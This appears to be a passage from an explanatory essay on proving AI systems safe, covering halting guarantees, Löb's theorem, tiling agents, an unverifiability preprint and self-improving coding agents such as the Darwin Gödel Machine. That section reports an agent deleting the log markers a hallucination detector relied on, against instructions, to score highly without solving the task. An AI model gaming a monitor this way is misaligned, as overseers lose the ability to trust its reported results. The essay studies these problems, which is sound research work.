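Suppose the network's input has a fixed length of L bits, and a program called a judge can tell whether any given output is acceptable. Whether every output is acceptable is then decidable, because one can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each result, but there are usually too many inputs to test. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, and if each number is stored in 32 bits, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues call 2⁸⁰ steps tractable,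 but a single machine running a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to complete them.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge each time the network is used. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. As with Sha's sorting program, the final output meets the requirement whatever the unverified part does. All the difficulty then lies in writing the judge, as they acknowledge.

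An agent's running time is harder to bound than that of a single run of a network, because the agent runs a language model repeatedly until the model's output signals that the task is finished, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls with time, so that continuing eventually lowers the agent's total reward. The counter is more dependable, because the reward works only if training produces an agent that maximises it.

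Guaranteed halting is also less powerful than the paper's title suggests. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, given a number n, runs another program, M, for n steps and prints 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always finishes, but it prints 0 for every n exactly when M runs forever, so no checker can decide for every M whether it always prints 0. To make the question decidable, designers must limit the length of the input as well as the running time. Melo and colleagues add that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned with what people want, but doesn't make the system aligned. For example, an agent that always stops within 1,000 steps can still send a harmful email at step 3.

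### What refusal costs

The simplest policy these theorems allow is to refuse every program that comes without a proof. The more useful programs lack a proof, the more this policy wrongly rejects. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for a very crude rule, which admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% for those with three states to 47.3% for those with five, because larger machines more often contain a forbidden operation that they never reach. Better verifiers reject far fewer safe programs. His more careful methods reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, and were never wrong. These figures are a poor guide to commercial software, where programs are far longer but their authors usually have a reason to believe they work, which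 a proof can follow.

Trained networks are even harder to prove safe, though not because of the halting problem. A network with inputs of limited length is a finite calculation, so a computer could in principle answer any exactly stated question about it. The obstacles are the size of the calculation and the lack of an exact statement of what "safe" means, which also keep the ACAS Xu method from working on language models. A regulator who demanded a proof of general harmlessness would have to refuse every large language model in use today.

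The same demand is much easier to meet for the programs that a model writes. As with CryptoProver's proofs, the gatekeeper can ignore who or what wrote them. An agent that can't find a proof can write a different program that is easier to prove. This works for rules that someone can state exactly, such as "never writes outside this folder". The agent has to produce a new proof when the program changes, and a gatekeeper that is itself a program may one day need replacing too. J. P. Gumbau Mezquita derived related limits in June 2026 for systems that keep improving themselves.

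## Systems that must prove their successors safe

A proof about a program covers only the verified version. If the program rewrites itself or builds a replacement, the proof still holds for the old version but does not cover the one now running. AI systems already take part in such changes. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that rewrite the ordinary software around them, and systems whose discoveries feed back into the development of AI.

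Suppose the payment program with the 100-pound limit may also replace its own code, and installs a faster version that leaves out the test. The old version never overpaid, but the new one can. To rule this out, the property has to include the choice of successor:

a version is safe if it keeps the total within 100 pounds and installs only safe versions.

If the first version has this property, then by induction every later version does too. Soares and colleagues' fourth criterion for a shutdown button is a similar requirement. Later versions also inherit any error in the specification, because each one preserves the same rule.

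The hard part is that each version has to judge whether the next is safe. If the successor is more capable, its builder can't list in advance everything it will do, so the builder has to approve the successor's way of reasoning instead.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher tries out pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that ends with a statement of this form:

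utility of switching to the rewrite at time t > utility of keeping the present program at time t.

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the present program might still do, including finding a better rewrite later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine begins with a very general method that needs a long set-up phase, but it can earn the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

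The theorem concerns utility, which need not include safety. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine would accept a rewrite that produced more of these inputs by harmful means, unless other axioms penalized the harm. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true, since a consistent system can still prove false statements.

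The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much without a proof either. That is doubtful, since engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests.

A less obvious problem is whether the machine can rely on its own proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the effort. But a faster searcher also installs later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they will be good in general, the machine would have to prove that the conclusions of its future proofs will be true.

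### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system can't do this. Let T be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, which is enough for it to express statements about its own proofs. Write □A for "T proves A". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves "if □A, then A", then T proves A.

So unless T can prove A, it cannot prove that a proof of A in T would be reliable. If T could prove "if □A, then A" for every statement A, it could do so for "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. Therefore, no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

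The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which Gödel had shown how to construct. L is equivalent to "if □L, then A". Suppose T proves "if □A, then A". T can then reason as follows:

1. Assume □L. Because L is equivalent to "if □L, then A", T proves that conditional.
2. Whenever T proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. T therefore proves □L as well.
3. From these two results T proves A, so □A holds.
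4. By the supposition, A follows.

These steps prove "if □L, then A", which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and A follows from L and □L.

### A chain of three agents

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this theorem to agents that build other agents. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern could repeat like tiles on a floor.

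Suppose an agent takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T. From the successor's design, the agent can prove:

if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).

What it needs to prove is:

if the successor does b, then b is safe.

The missing step is "if □(b is safe), then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. So the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work things out for itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

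An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁.

| Agent | System it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | T₂ | One that uses T₁, such as Ben |
| Ben | T₁ | One that uses T₀, such as Cy |
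| Cy | T₀ | None that uses T₀ |

Trust falls by one level with each new agent, so every agent can prove less than its builder, which is the opposite of self-improvement. The designers could start at T₁₀₀₀ and get a thousand successions. They could also combine all the numbered systems into one, which would let an agent using it approve a successor at any level. But that level would still be finite, and it would fall by one with each later succession.

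### Partial ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the countdown, though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. One, parametric polymorphism, replaces the level with an unspecified number κ. No agent gives κ a value, so every builder and successor can use the same system. That system includes the rule that if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

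The drawback is that the agent acts on conditional conclusions, such as "this is safe if κ is greater than 3", when the system can't prove that κ is greater than 3. People outside the system can see that κ could be any number, however large, and that the action's safety doesn't depend on κ. The agent follows a rule that relies on this argument, but the agent can't derive the argument.

Too much trust causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Suppose a series of agents has to make sure someone eventually presses a button. Today's agent concludes that it doesn't need to press the button, because its successor will either press it or make sure a later agent does. Every agent reaches the same conclusion, so nobody ever presses it. A deadline prevents this, but then the agents' trust in their successors has to end by the deadline.

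Another way to weaken self-trust is to use probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied systems that assign probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Their condition, called reflection, is that if the probability the system assigns to a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does.

Ranges are needed because of sentences like G, which is equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.5". Suppose the system assigned probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities. If G's probability were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G. If G's probability were 0.5 or more, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory. Under the weaker condition, G can have a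 probability of exactly 0.5. The system then assigns probability 1 to the statement that G's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 0.5, but it remains uncertain whether that probability is below 0.5.

This approach gives up exact self-knowledge. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination problem can return. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm, the logical inductor, that learns to trust its own later beliefs. It can run on a computer in principle, but it is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they concern beliefs rather than the safety of actions.

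### The June 2026 unverifiability paper

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much broader claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper is a preprint, and some of its conclusions go beyond its proofs.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that, for a fixed system, no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. For unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. For finite systems, the argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every specification in first-order logic whether it holds in all finite structures. The intended reply to Melo and colleagues is that even if a checker can exhaustively examine any one halting machine, it can't answer every question about all finite machines at once.

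These theorems are standard, but whether a safety proof has to settle such questions is a modelling choice. A developer usually needs one specification to hold on particular hardware. Even a proof about infinitely many cases may be easy, as it was for the payment program.

For a system that changes, the paper represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether

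x is safe exactly when Φ(x) is safe.

This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. It needs some assumptions about safety and about Φ:

- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and Φ doesn't make it safe.
- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- If two programs behave identically, their next versions do too.

The treatment of silent programs is odd, because doing nothing is often the safe state, but a similar proof works if silence counts as safe. The last assumption matters more, because real rewriting depends on a program's text, and two programs that behave alike may have very different code to improve.

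Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when someone knows the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a version that answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The theorem holds in this example only because it is undecidable whether the present version is safe.

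The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose the next version answers input n only if the present version does not output 0 for any input up to n. If the present version answers every input, the next version is safe exactly when the present one never outputs 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever outputs 0, because the program might do so only once some other program has stopped.

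The paper also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. But a fixed boundary like Moon and Varshney's could prevent an agent from ever reading a file outside its workspace, even if the agent keeps rewriting its planner. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when designers restrict the permitted changes, which somewhat limits self-improvement.

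Two further claims concern checkers. The first is that supervising an AGI with another AGI only moves the problem, because an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises. This is a fair concern about supervisors that have to predict behaviour, but a small program can check a proof that a far more capable system found. The second is that, for any honest check of limited size, some unsafe system will pass it at every stage of the system's evolution. The proof assumes that the checker looks only at behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so it applies to tests but not to a checker that verifies an invariant from the code.

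### Testing each change instead

Schmidhuber's design long remained theoretical. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The later systems built on this idea dropped the requirement of proof. In the best-known example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one coding agent and confuse another.

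The system starts with a single coding agent, built on a language model that stays fixed. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

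After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. Progress slowed when the original agent made all the modifications or when the system kept only the latest version, so both self-modification and the archive seem to matter.

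Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour. But they warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities, that a flaw in the benchmark could get worse over generations, and that the code could become too complex for people to oversee.

One of their experiments shows how this can happen. They tried to reduce how often agents claimed to have used tools that they had never run. A detector looked for markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a high score without solving the problem.

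Tests that haven't been gamed can also miss rare faults. The most promising agents were tested on 200 SWE-bench tasks. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 tasks has about an 82% chance of not appearing in those 200, and every descendant of the faulty agent may inherit it.

An agent that is better at coding may not be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further improvement. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, leaving less opportunity to test each version before it acts.

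### Whether real systems need self-trust

One objection is that no real system has needed to prove its own reasoning sound. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic without such a proof, and engineers replace software after checking the new version. The designers of a self-improving AI could do the same if they prevented it from changing the checker or the specification. Each new version would come with a proof for the checker to verify, as in proof-carrying code.

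Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the AI from proving that its successors will act only on proofs that the checker accepts, because that is a fact about how the programs work. People who trust the checker's logic can then conclude that the actions are safe, which the system can't conclude for itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed outer layer, though that layer relies on tests rather than proofs. Its agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents.

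Researchers who worked on the obstacle reply that a fixed checker may eventually be replaced. A faster checker is easy to approve if someone can prove that it accepts the same proofs as the old one. A successor that needs a stronger logic is harder to approve, because the old logic can't prove the new one sound. If people approve each such change on ordinary evidence, the small risks add up over many changes. An AI might also become able to improve itself before anyone, including the AI, knows how to judge such changes reliably.

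The objection is convincing for systems whose outer layer stays fixed, and the reply applies to systems that can revise the standards they use to judge their own changes. Some developers are already loosening the restriction that the outer layer stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.
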